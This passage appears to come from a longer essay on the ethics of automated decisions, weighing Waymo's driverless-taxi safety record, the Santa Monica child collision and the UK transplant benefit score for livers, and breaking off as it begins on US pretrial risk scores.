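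### The record and the benchmark

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 47 fewer. This implies about 50 crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. Waymo's updated figures, which run to the end of June and cover 271.3 million miles, show a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes. This implies about 58 for human drivers and still 3 for Waymo. These counts include every such crash involving a Waymo taxi, whoever was at fault.

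Three is a small number, so Waymo may have been lucky. A fleet that averaged nine serious crashes over that distance would still have three or fewer about one time in fifty. But even nine would be about 85% below the human figure, so luck can't explain most of the difference. Crashes that injure anyone are more numerous, and Waymo had about 183 of them, 82% fewer than the 1,024 expected of human drivers.

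The whole comparison depends on the expected numbers, which are estimates. Waymo makes them from state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because the fair comparison for a single company's fleet is the crash rate per driver. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo also adjusts for location, because taxis go where the customers are and dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It gives the most weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its own cars drive most.

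The last adjustment is for crashes that people never report to the police. Federal researchers estimate that these make up 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to match. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes drops from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's 183 is still 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

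Federal rules require Waymo to report any crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo counts an injury as serious if the police recorded it as serious. When Waymo can't get the police report in time, it marks the crash as unknown, so the count of three could still rise.

None of this shows whether the taxis kill fewer people. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 40,000 deaths is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, or a little over three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average American driver would have one death or none over that distance about one time in six, so even a very good record would prove little. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to test deaths separately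 and includes them in its serious-injury figure. If the taxis killed 80% fewer people, about 830 million miles would probably be enough to show it, since two deaths instead of the expected ten would be unlikely to happen by chance. At four million miles a week, the fleet would reach that total in just under three years.

### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists, 82% fewer with motorcyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. The study also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The fleet has now driven almost five times as many miles, and none of these reductions has shrunk. The reduction in serious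 injuries has grown to 95%, so Waymo's rate has fallen from about 15% of the human rate to about 5%.

Peer reviewers can't check data that only the company has, and Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that critics want more independent evaluations for this reason. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published one called *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers removed duplicates from the crash reports that driverless-car companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, then judged that an ordinary person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 900,509 in 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, which works out to about 200 over Waymo's distance.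 Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than theirs, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher. The Austin result means very little, because the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have about two crashes.

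IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and Waymo's competitors don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. That is a serious gap in the rules, but it is not a good reason to doubt Waymo's results. For its serious-injury rate to be as high as that of human drivers, Waymo would have to have reported about 19 times the miles it actually drove.

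Critics also point out that the taxis keep to city streets that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison is fair in this respect, since the human drivers were on the same kinds of street in the same counties. Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks the results are stronger because they are consistent from place to place. But they don't apply to a snowbound village. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns against assuming that a car that can drive itself in one environment will do so equally well in others. So far, Waymo's record supports deploying its cars in places like those where they already drive, but it is not evidence about other companies' cars.

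The choice of benchmark is more debatable. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and one might want a machine to match a careful driver instead. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring what its cars change, and that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used a harder benchmark, human drivers in recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers. The study addresses the suspicion that Waymo is just comparing new cars with old ones, but not the objection about drunk and distracted drivers. Still, careful drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as average ones to match an 82% reduction.

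A fleet with a low crash rate can also have a specific, dangerous fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo said the new software was fully installed. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so none of this appears in the injury figures. The case is a good example of Cave and colleagues' worry about a single software fault repeated across a whole fleet.

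### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the basic facts. The taxi had just dropped a passenger at the school and was empty. It was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across, emerging from behind a large SUV. The taxi braked but still hit her, near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

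Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

However, a human "in the same situation" here means one who is also doing 17 mph when the child appears. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Axios that a careful driver would already have slowed down amid the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it noted the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars nearby, and said it would examine whether the taxi had shown appropriate caution (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

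A rough calculation supports Koopman. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so braking from 17 mph to 6 mph removed 289 minus 36, or 253, units of energy. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, the car would have had only 225 units. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her.

Waymo's claim came from an older model of human driving. In June 2026 the company replaced it with the Reference Driver, which it describes as a benchmark for a careful, competent human. According to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), the main difference is that the new model can reproduce how a person behaves leading up to a crash, which is the part of driving Koopman was talking about. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026, so the taxi may have reacted better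 than a human could, even if a good driver would have driven more wisely beforehand.

### The cost of waiting

Even if the taxi should have slowed down, keeping such cars off the roads until they stop making mistakes like this would also hurt people. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, suspending it for a year would allow about 45 crashes that would otherwise not happen, and the people hurt in them would also have grounds for complaint.

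The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled the national effects of deploying cars that are only slightly safer than people and of waiting years for much better ones. It found, in Waymo's summary, that deploying earlier could prevent more harm. As an illustration, if driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving today and were just 20% safer than people, they would save about 800 lives a year. If the country instead waited five years for cars that were 90% safer, about 4,000 more people would die in the meantime. Waiting would save more lives overall only if early deployment delayed the better cars.

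A run of shocking deaths might turn the public against the technology, or companies might lose interest in safety once regulators let them onto the road. But companies also learn from the miles their cars drive. The argument for deploying early is weakest when nobody knows whether the cars are safer than human drivers. That was true of every company when it started, and it is still true of those that don't publish their mileage.

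The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that once they are safer, it should be illegal for people to drive. A human driver would then be like a drunk robot, imposing risks that no regulator would tolerate from a machine. The argument is persuasive if one considers only pedestrians, but it requires cars that are safer everywhere people drive, and Waymo has not shown this for mountain roads or snow. Less drastic measures may also provide much of the benefit. Hölzer cites road safety researchers who think that a human driver with good assistance technology could, under some conditions, be at least as safe as a fully automated car. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, prevents about half of rear-end crashes. Waymo responds that these make up only about a quarter of all crashes, and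 that cities can adopt both technologies.

### People who would have been safe

Different people die depending on whether a city waits to allow driverless taxis. If a driverless taxi kills someone whom a human driver would have spared, the family can accept every figure above and still raise the same objection as the 20 families in the imaginary city.

Waymo's figures at least put an upper limit on the number of such people. Suppose a human would have avoided all 3 of the serious crashes. The taxis would then have prevented 58 and caused 3, and a council would refuse that trade only if it thought causing such a crash was more than 19 times as bad as failing to prevent one. On the same assumption, the taxis would have prevented 1,024 injury crashes of every kind and caused 183, a ratio of 5.6. That is better than the imaginary city's 3.5, but someone who puts very great weight on not causing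 harm could still refuse. These are worst cases, because humans would surely have had some of the same crashes, and in others a human driver hit the taxi.

The victims also differ in kind. These are Waymo's figures for some of the main types of injury crash up to June 2026:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
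| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. A person hurt in a Waymo crash is therefore more likely to have been in a car in a rear-end collision, and much less likely to have been on foot or crossing a junction. Yet even rear-end collisions are about half as common as they would be with human drivers. Hölzer warns that a system built to minimise crashes could shift danger from people in cars to people on foot, but Waymo's record so far suggests the opposite.

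This gives the taxis a strong ex ante justification, since pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all had better prospects with them on the road. The justification is incomplete, though, because the figures sort people by how they were travelling and not by age, height or disability. Hölzer notes that sensors have more trouble detecting small objects, which puts children at a disadvantage, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. The published averages would look the same even if pedestrians as a whole were much safer but children were only slightly safer, or less safe. Waymo or NHTSA could check this by breaking the figures down further.

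If it were enough to object that a particular victim would otherwise have been safe, we would have to reject ordinary road improvements too. When a city replaces a junction with a roundabout, it changes the timing of every journey through it. Fewer people die there, but eventually someone dies who would have passed safely through the old junction, and few would say that the city should have left it alone. A driverless car differs in an important way because it can kill someone directly, while a roundabout only changes where drivers go. This is a reason to give the deaths it causes more weight, investigate each one and compensate the family. But the extra weight would have to be very large to outweigh a 95% reduction.

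Driverless taxis can also create different victims by adding traffic. Waymo says that total driving would have to rise by over 80% before its cars led to more crashes. For trips that people would have made by car anyway, that figure is too low, because at 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo's cars could drive more than five times as far before injury crashes rose. But a taxi ride that replaces a train journey, or one that nobody would otherwise have taken, only adds risk. Waymo has about two injury crashes for every three million miles it drives, and the comparison with human drivers doesn't apply to people hurt on these extra rides, which would not otherwise have been made by car.

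### Whether a car may favour its passengers

Companies can also move risk from one person to another on purpose. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a Google patent for a car driving between a large truck and a small car. To minimise the overall danger, the car moves slightly away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers have slightly fewer crashes, while drivers of small cars have slightly more without being asked. Goodall, a transport engineer, thinks such choices matter more than the famous dilemmas in which a car must kill either a child or its passenger, because cars make such small choices all the time.

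Another of the patents he discusses shows how easily a company could favour its passengers. A car waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light must decide whether to pull out for a better view. The software rates how bad each possible accident would be and multiplies that rating by the accident's probability. In the patent's example, getting hit by an oncoming vehicle is rated 20,000 and has a probability of 0.01%, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian is rated 100,000 and has a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. The figures are only illustrations, but an engineer who cut the pedestrian rating to 10,000 would make the car take more risks with pedestrians, and onlookers could not tell.

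A driver may refuse to swerve off a bridge to save five pedestrians, because people don't usually have to sacrifice themselves for strangers. The driver's car might not have the same freedom, because a government approves its software for the whole population and has to treat everyone's life as equally valuable. Eggert concludes that if regulators must forbid cars to favour their passengers, then a car must not do for its owner what the owner could permissibly do alone. Surveys don't help much, since Goodall reports strong disagreement about how much risk passengers should bear to protect pedestrians.

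The case for favouring passengers is weaker for taxis than for private cars. People in danger may put themselves first, but a taxi company isn't in danger. If it protected its customers at the expense of pedestrians, it would be selling them safety taken from other people. Taxis are also often empty, as in Santa Monica. Still, a taxi isn't obliged to sacrifice its passenger by driving off a bridge. Hölzer thinks cars should brake by default in a crash instead of swerving, partly because current systems can't always tell how many people are in front of them, let alone who they are. Braking in lane also avoids endangering someone new to protect someone else.

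### Who answers for a crash

It is less clear who is to blame when a driverless taxi hits a child than when a careless human driver does. Robert Sparrow described this responsibility gap, initially for autonomous weapons. The more autonomously a machine acts, the less people can predict or control what it does. It then seems unfair to blame the programmers for a choice they built the machine to make for itself, or the user for a choice they had no part in. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use machines that leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause.

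One reply is that victims can be compensated even if no one is to blame. Eggert points out that punishment requires blame, but owing money does not. People can owe compensation because they innocently caused a harm, benefited from it, or just belong to a community that shares such costs. Insurance already works partly like this. Every driverless-car company could contribute to a fund that pays victims' families without requiring them to prove that any engineer was careless. This reply works well for medical bills and lost income, but it does nothing for a family that wants someone to admit wrongdoing.

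People could also accept responsibility in advance in return for the benefits of the machine. A passenger has no say in how the taxi drives, so any responsibility they accepted would be a legal fiction. The company is a better candidate because it profits from every mile and can change the software. Eggert sees a difficulty even with the company, because the principle that those who benefit should pay normally applies to people who have benefited from an injustice, whereas the main benefit of the taxis may be fewer injuries, which the whole city shares. She also leaves open whether anyone could have a duty to accept responsibility, and whether others could enforce it. A city could get around the problem of enforcement by making acceptance a condition of the company's licence.

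Others deny that there is a gap, because they think the fault lies with the makers. A company that deploys its cars knowing they may cause a certain harm may be reckless, and one that misses a danger it should have noticed is negligent. The school bus cases fit this description. Waymo knew about the problem and issued a fix, and NHTSA is now asking whether the fix worked. If a taxi now hit a child getting off a bus, the company could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Santa Monica is a harder case, but if investigators decide that 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour, they will be criticising a speed that people at Waymo could have programmed differently.

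Eggert objects that this view underestimates how independently such machines act, since even software that follows fixed rules can behave in ways nobody predicts. She is right that such behavior will cause some crashes. After years of competent testing, a taxi might still mistake an unusual shadow for open road, and nobody would be at fault. But she also says that autonomy comes in degrees, and a taxi on mapped streets, with remote staff to advise it and a regulator that can order a recall, has much less of it than the machines Sparrow had in mind. For taxis, the gap is real but probably narrow. It is widest for punishment, because a reckless driver can go to prison, while a company usually pays a fine.

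Suppose some gap in accountability remains however carefully everyone behaves. Eggert asks whether it is better to have more harm, with wrongdoers who can be punished and made to compensate their victims, or less harm with nobody to hold to account. She thinks that putting wrongs right has value in itself, so if two systems hurt equally many people, we should prefer the one that leaves someone answerable. Some would go further and make accountability a condition for using such machines at all. But she finds it fetishistic to prefer more harm just because somebody can make amends for it. Accountability matters because people's rights matter, and the best way to protect a right is to prevent its violation. She doesn't settle how to weigh accountability against reducing harm, and expects the answer to vary from case to case.

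On Waymo's figures, keeping human drivers for the sake of accountability would mean accepting 58 serious crashes, many with a driver to blame, to avoid 3 that might have no one to blame. Few of the additional victims would accept that trade, especially as many human drivers are never punished either. A city can reduce the conflict without giving up the safer cars by requiring companies to hand over their video, sensor records and mileage. This evidence would help establish what happened and give victims much of what they need to press a claim. After the Santa Monica crash, the former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings called on Waymo to release its video so that others could see what the girl had been doing before she emerged.

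## The British score that decides who is offered a liver

A donated liver usually goes to one patient, and everyone else who could have used it keeps waiting, whereas a driverless taxi can make every group of road users safer at once. At the end of March 2025, 781 people in the United Kingdom were on the list for a liver, and surgeons had carried out 874 transplants from dead donors in the previous year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation* (2025). Since March 2018, this public body, which shares out donated organs, has ranked most adults on the list by a formula called the transplant benefit score.

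The score applies only to livers from brain-dead donors. When a donor dies because the heart stops, the transplant is about twice as likely to fail. These livers go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Until 2018, doctors chose the recipients for both kinds of liver. Each centre received livers from its own part of the country, and its doctors generally gave them to the patients they thought needed them most.

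### From two predictions to one offer

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group in 2013 to find a better system. The group had to recommend the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list, according to the organisation's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). It could have ranked patients by need, which puts whoever would die soonest without a transplant first, or by utility, which favours whoever would live longest with one. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the sickest patients may not live long after surgery, but ranking by utility leaves more of them to die waiting. In November 2014 the group chose to rank patients by transplant benefit, which is how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one.

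Two statistical models, built from the records of past patients, estimate that benefit. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts how long they would survive with the liver on offer. Both look five years ahead, so neither can predict more than 1,826 days. The score is the second prediction minus the first. A patient predicted to survive 1,500 days with the liver and 400 without it would score 1,100.

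The models use 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, blood tests such as bilirubin and creatinine, fluid in the abdomen, kidney support and, for people with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. The donor facts include age, diabetes and cause of death, so the ranking of patients can change from one liver to the next. Waiting time doesn't count, because research found counting it didn't help meet any of the three goals.

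Several groups are offered a liver before the patients whom the score ranks. NHS Blood and Transplant first offers a liver from an adult donor to super-urgent patients, who will die soon without one. It then offers the liver to children with a rare liver cancer and a few other priority cases, and after them to people who also need a new bowel, heart or lung. If the liver is suitable for splitting, children and very small adults are offered the smaller part first.

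The remaining livers go to the ordinary adult list, which has two branches. For each liver, a computer picks a branch at random, with a 90% chance of picking the one for chronic liver disease and liver cancer. In that branch, it excludes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg and ranks the rest by score. The other branch, with a 10% chance, is for people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, which can make life miserable but are unlikely to cause death soon. The computer ranks these patients by waiting time instead of score.

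The centre treating the top-ranked patient then has 45 minutes to accept the liver, for that patient only. If it refuses, the next patient gets the offer. Surgeons can therefore refuse the computer's choice but can't pick a different patient. They refuse often, and one patient received 34 offers, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Over the seven and a half years reviewed, 2,389 livers went to patients on the branch that the score ranks, compared with a total of 6,623 transplants from dead donors. For people further down the ranking, the decision is automated, since no doctor compares their case with the recipient's before the liver goes to someone else.

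### Equally ill, differently ranked

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested how a patient's age affects the allocation score. They took the ages and blood tests of 1,808 people the Scottish transplant unit had assessed since 2002, filled in the remaining inputs with representative synthetic data, and calculated each person's score. They then compared patients aged 60 or over with patients aged 25 to 49. Both groups had a median of 56 on UKELD, the British scale for the severity of liver disease, and they also matched on the American and European scales. But the older group's median allocation score was almost twice as high.

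| Median | 60 and over | 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Predicted days alive without one | 263 | 861 |
| Difference between these medians | 1,336 | 712 |
| Median score | 1,317 | 706 |

(The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences is not the difference between two medians.)

Almost all of the gap comes from the predictions without a transplant, which differ by 598 days, compared with 26 days for the predictions with one. Some older patients scored high enough to expect an offer while their disease was still too mild to meet the minimum UKELD of 49 for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent, before they could expect one.

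The ranking could still be right, because UKELD leaves out age, and a 65-year-old may well die sooner than a 35-year-old with identical blood tests. But it is hard to know how much sooner, because few people wait for years without either getting a transplant or leaving the list. Of the 1,884 adults who joined the list between March 2014 and March 2016, only 104 were still on it two years later. The typical younger patient's 861 days without a transplant is longer than that, so it falls in a period where the models have few real cases to learn from. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions less accurate.

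The United States and Eurotransplant, which shares organs among Germany and several other countries, avoid the problem by leaving age out. They rank patients mainly by MELD, a severity score based on blood tests, and put the sickest first. Most countries do something similar because survival after a transplant is hard to predict, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* A 35-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same MELD have the same priority, and Attia and colleagues found no preference for older patients under either system. Without some upper limit on severity, however, livers may go to people too sick to benefit from them, as *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* points out.

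### What a five-year limit leaves out

According to the annual report, 83% of adults survive at least five years after a planned first transplant, so most recipients outlive the score's five-year limit. The health service set that limit because it lacked longer-term data when the scheme began, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 27 extra years and the older one 11. But over the first five years, the younger patient would gain only two years and the older one four, so the older patient gets the liver. A ten-year limit would still favour the older patient, by nine years to seven. The younger patient moves ahead only when the limit exceeds 14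 years.

When most recipients outlive the limit, predicted survival with a transplant is nearly the same for everybody, so the ranking depends mostly on who would die soonest without one. The Edinburgh figures show this effect. Even if surgeons could guarantee the typical younger patient five years of life, that patient would score only 965 (1,826 days minus the 861 predicted without a transplant), still far below the older group's median of 1,317. The working group had rejected ranking by need in favour of benefit, but with this limit the score often ranks patients much as a measure of need that included age would.

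American estimates over a longer period give some idea of what the limit leaves out. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates that a transplant adds 4.93 years of life for people aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.67 for those aged 70 or over. These estimates also have a cut-off, so they probably understate what the youngest gain, and they compare whole age groups rather than equally ill patients. Still, they don't support giving people in their sixties nearly twice the score of people in their thirties and forties, or strongly favouring the young.

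### Whether fewer people die waiting

NHS Blood and Transplant expected the scheme to reduce deaths on the waiting list and increase the years of life gained from donated livers. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) make the health service's case that the scheme has worked. Before the launch, they simulated offering livers to a separate group of past patients, ranked by predicted survival without a transplant, by predicted survival with one, or by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference gave the best results for deaths and years of life. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the list fell significantly, and survival after a transplant was no worse.

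The ninety-month review covers a longer period. The table shows what happened to adults on the ordinary list, by when they joined. It leaves out those who joined in the year before the change, because they waited partly under each system. "Lost" refers to patients who died or left the list because their condition had worsened, including a few who moved to the super-urgent list.

| Joined in year from 20 March | Patients | Transplant within a year | Lost within a year | Lost within two years |
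|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 959 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015 | 925 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016 | 924 | 71% | 11% | not given |
| 2018 | 986 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019 | 978 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020 | 825 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021 | 1,038 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022 | 1,016 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023 | 927 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first six months only) |

Among all patients, including some who joined the list in 2024, the share who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year fell from 10.9% to 8.6%. At the old rate, about 150 more people would have died or become too ill. The two-year share fell less, from 12.9% to 11.1%, and among people who joined from March 2022 onwards it was 12.2%, close to the old rate. Some of the people who now survive their first year on the list may be dying in their second.

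However, the supply of livers shrank over the same period. Transplants from brain-dead donors fell from 813 in the year before the scheme to 561 in 2024/25, and the other kind of donor made up only some of the difference, so one would expect deaths to have risen rather than fallen. A fairer test, which compares two years in which similar shares of patients got a transplant, suggests that targeting improved. Of the patients who joined the list in 2016, 71% had a transplant within a year and 11% were lost, compared with 70% and 8% of those who joined in 2019.

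The claim of fewer deaths therefore holds for the first year of waiting, and for the scheme's early patients over two years as well. It is less clear that the score caused the reduction. In March 2018 the health service also began sharing these livers nationally instead of leaving each region to use its own, and a national list ranked by need might have saved as many people. Only the simulation separates the two changes, and it relied on the same kind of predictions as the score. The review found no significant change in survival at 90 days or one year after a transplant, so the lower death rate has not come with worse results from surgery.

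### Who has the strongest claim?

Someone who wants to maximise total years of life should like the idea behind the score but not its limit on the years counted. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which uses American data, argues that ranking by survival benefit can maximise the years of life available to a whole waiting list. The ranking can do this only if it counts those years. Predictions become less reliable further into the future, which is a reason to give later years less weight, but the present score gives them no weight.

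If need means the risk of dying soon, and the predictions are right, then a 65-year-old with 263 days left needs a liver more than an equally ill 35-year-old with 861. The older patient can't wait, but the younger one may live long enough to receive a later liver. This is the best defence of the current ranking, and some evidence supports it. Attia and colleagues note that after the change, livers moved from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became equal across ages.

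Fairness between groups could reasonably mean equal death rates or equal priority for equally ill patients. The American and Eurotransplant rules come closer to the second standard. If liver disease kills older people faster, no ranking can satisfy both. Compared with ignoring age, counting it means that fewer older patients die waiting but younger patients wait longer.

People waiting for a liver care about their quality of life as well as surviving the wait. In the patient groups' statement, someone who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list recalls being too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa, and says, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another, who was 27 at transplant, had planned how to end their life if things got any worse. The score counts such days the same as any others. The patient groups accept that fewer people have died waiting, but they want quality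 of life to count too, though they concede that it is hard to measure fairly across different liver diseases.

The health service already makes an exception for one group to the rule of allocating livers by expected benefit alone. People with variant syndromes would rarely be offered a liver based on days of life gained, so the service reserves a tenth of the livers for them, roughly their share of new patients. To protect younger patients, it could reserve a share for them too and still use the score for everyone else.

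A different argument for favouring the young is fair innings. On this view, everyone has a claim to a reasonable span of life, so a person who has lived 35 years has a stronger claim to more than a person who has lived 65, even if both would gain the same amount. Many people seem to agree. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people recruited online to choose between imaginary kidney patients. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy won 94% of comparisons, while a 70-year-old with the same description won 56%.

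Forty years is an unusually large gap, though. Half of the adults who join the British liver list are between 46 and 62. If the choice is between a 48-year-old and a 60-year-old, as is typical, both have already lived much of a normal lifespan, so the argument gives much less reason to prefer the younger one. It also doesn't account for how soon either of them will die.

People whose disease comes early have little reason to accept the defence that the score treats everyone alike over a lifetime by putting them at a disadvantage when young and benefiting them when old. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), which scars the bile ducts, usually appears in a person's twenties or thirties, and only a transplant can save their life. Someone who already has it can't expect to need a first liver at 65 instead. The ex ante case for the score is therefore weak for these patients, just as the imaginary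 machine that cut the average risk of death was hard to justify to the wheelchair users whose risk it raised.

### Revisions and a planned replacement

By October 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant had revised the score twice. In October 2022 it updated the estimates behind both models, after its *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) had reported unexpected results from an earlier attempt to update them. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. Neither revision removed age or extended the five-year limit. Earlier, in September 2019, an untested software change had altered in error how many patients appeared in the ranking. The health service reversed the change eight days later.

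A formal review then went much further. Its September 2025 draft report recommended a score based on need, according to *NLOS*, a response by PSC Support, the charity for people with PSC. The new score would include quality of life and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients could appeal against their priority, and a public calculator would show how the score works. PSC Support welcomed these proposals, but it wants doctors to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system proves fair, because doctors have used those livers to help some patients whom the current score disadvantages.

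The committee had finished its work by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the effort to put the changes into practice. Rowe co-wrote the Edinburgh study. Doug Thorburn, whom Manas thanks for the review, co-wrote the health service's published defence of the score. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients by transplant benefit, with age among the inputs.

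### Wronged or only unlucky

Suppose a 35-year-old woman dies on the waiting list after a suitable liver goes to a 65-year-old man whom the score ranked above her. With too few livers, the health service could not save everyone. It failed to save her, whereas a car that hits a pedestrian causes the death. Many people think causing a death is worse than allowing one, but that doesn't strengthen her complaint, because the health service only allowed hers. She had no right to that particular liver, but she was owed a ranking that officials could justify to her as well as to him.

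If she lost the liver to him because he had months to live and she probably had years, she was unlucky, but she could accept that reason and would want it to count if their positions were reversed. She has a better complaint if she lost it because the calculation ignored everything after the fifth year. In 2018 officials could have answered that they lacked the data to look further ahead. That answer gets weaker as the data accumulate, and PSC Support reports that the health service has left other agreed adjustments to the scheme undone for more than five years. Someone who loses a liver because of a known flaw that officials had the time and means to correct has been wronged, even if nobody intended it.

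It would be hard to prove that any particular patient was in this position, because a longer limit would reorder the whole list and she might still have lost the liver to somebody else. But she should at least have been able to find out why she ranked where she did and to challenge any mistake. The health service would owe her that even if her ranking were correct. The review's proposed calculator and appeals would provide it without requiring more livers.

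## Risk scores for people awaiting trial

A pretrial risk score helps decide who loses their freedom, whereas the transplant benefit score helps decide who receives a scarce organ. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge chooses whether to release the person on a promise to return for trial, demand money first (cash bail), or keep them in jail. Because no court has convicted the person yet, the choice depends largely on a prediction of whether they will miss court or commit a crime if released.

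In August 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges. White couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, as McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. But some of the people judges release go on to hurt someone.

### From a record to a recommendation

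Most pretrial scores come from points tables simple enough to add up by hand. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), draws on about 750,000 past cases from 300 jurisdictions. It uses nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, and seven items from their record. It does not use race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

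For example, police might arrest a 21-year-old for stealing a car while an earlier charge against him is pending. He has one conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime), missed one court date last year and has never served a sentence. The points come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
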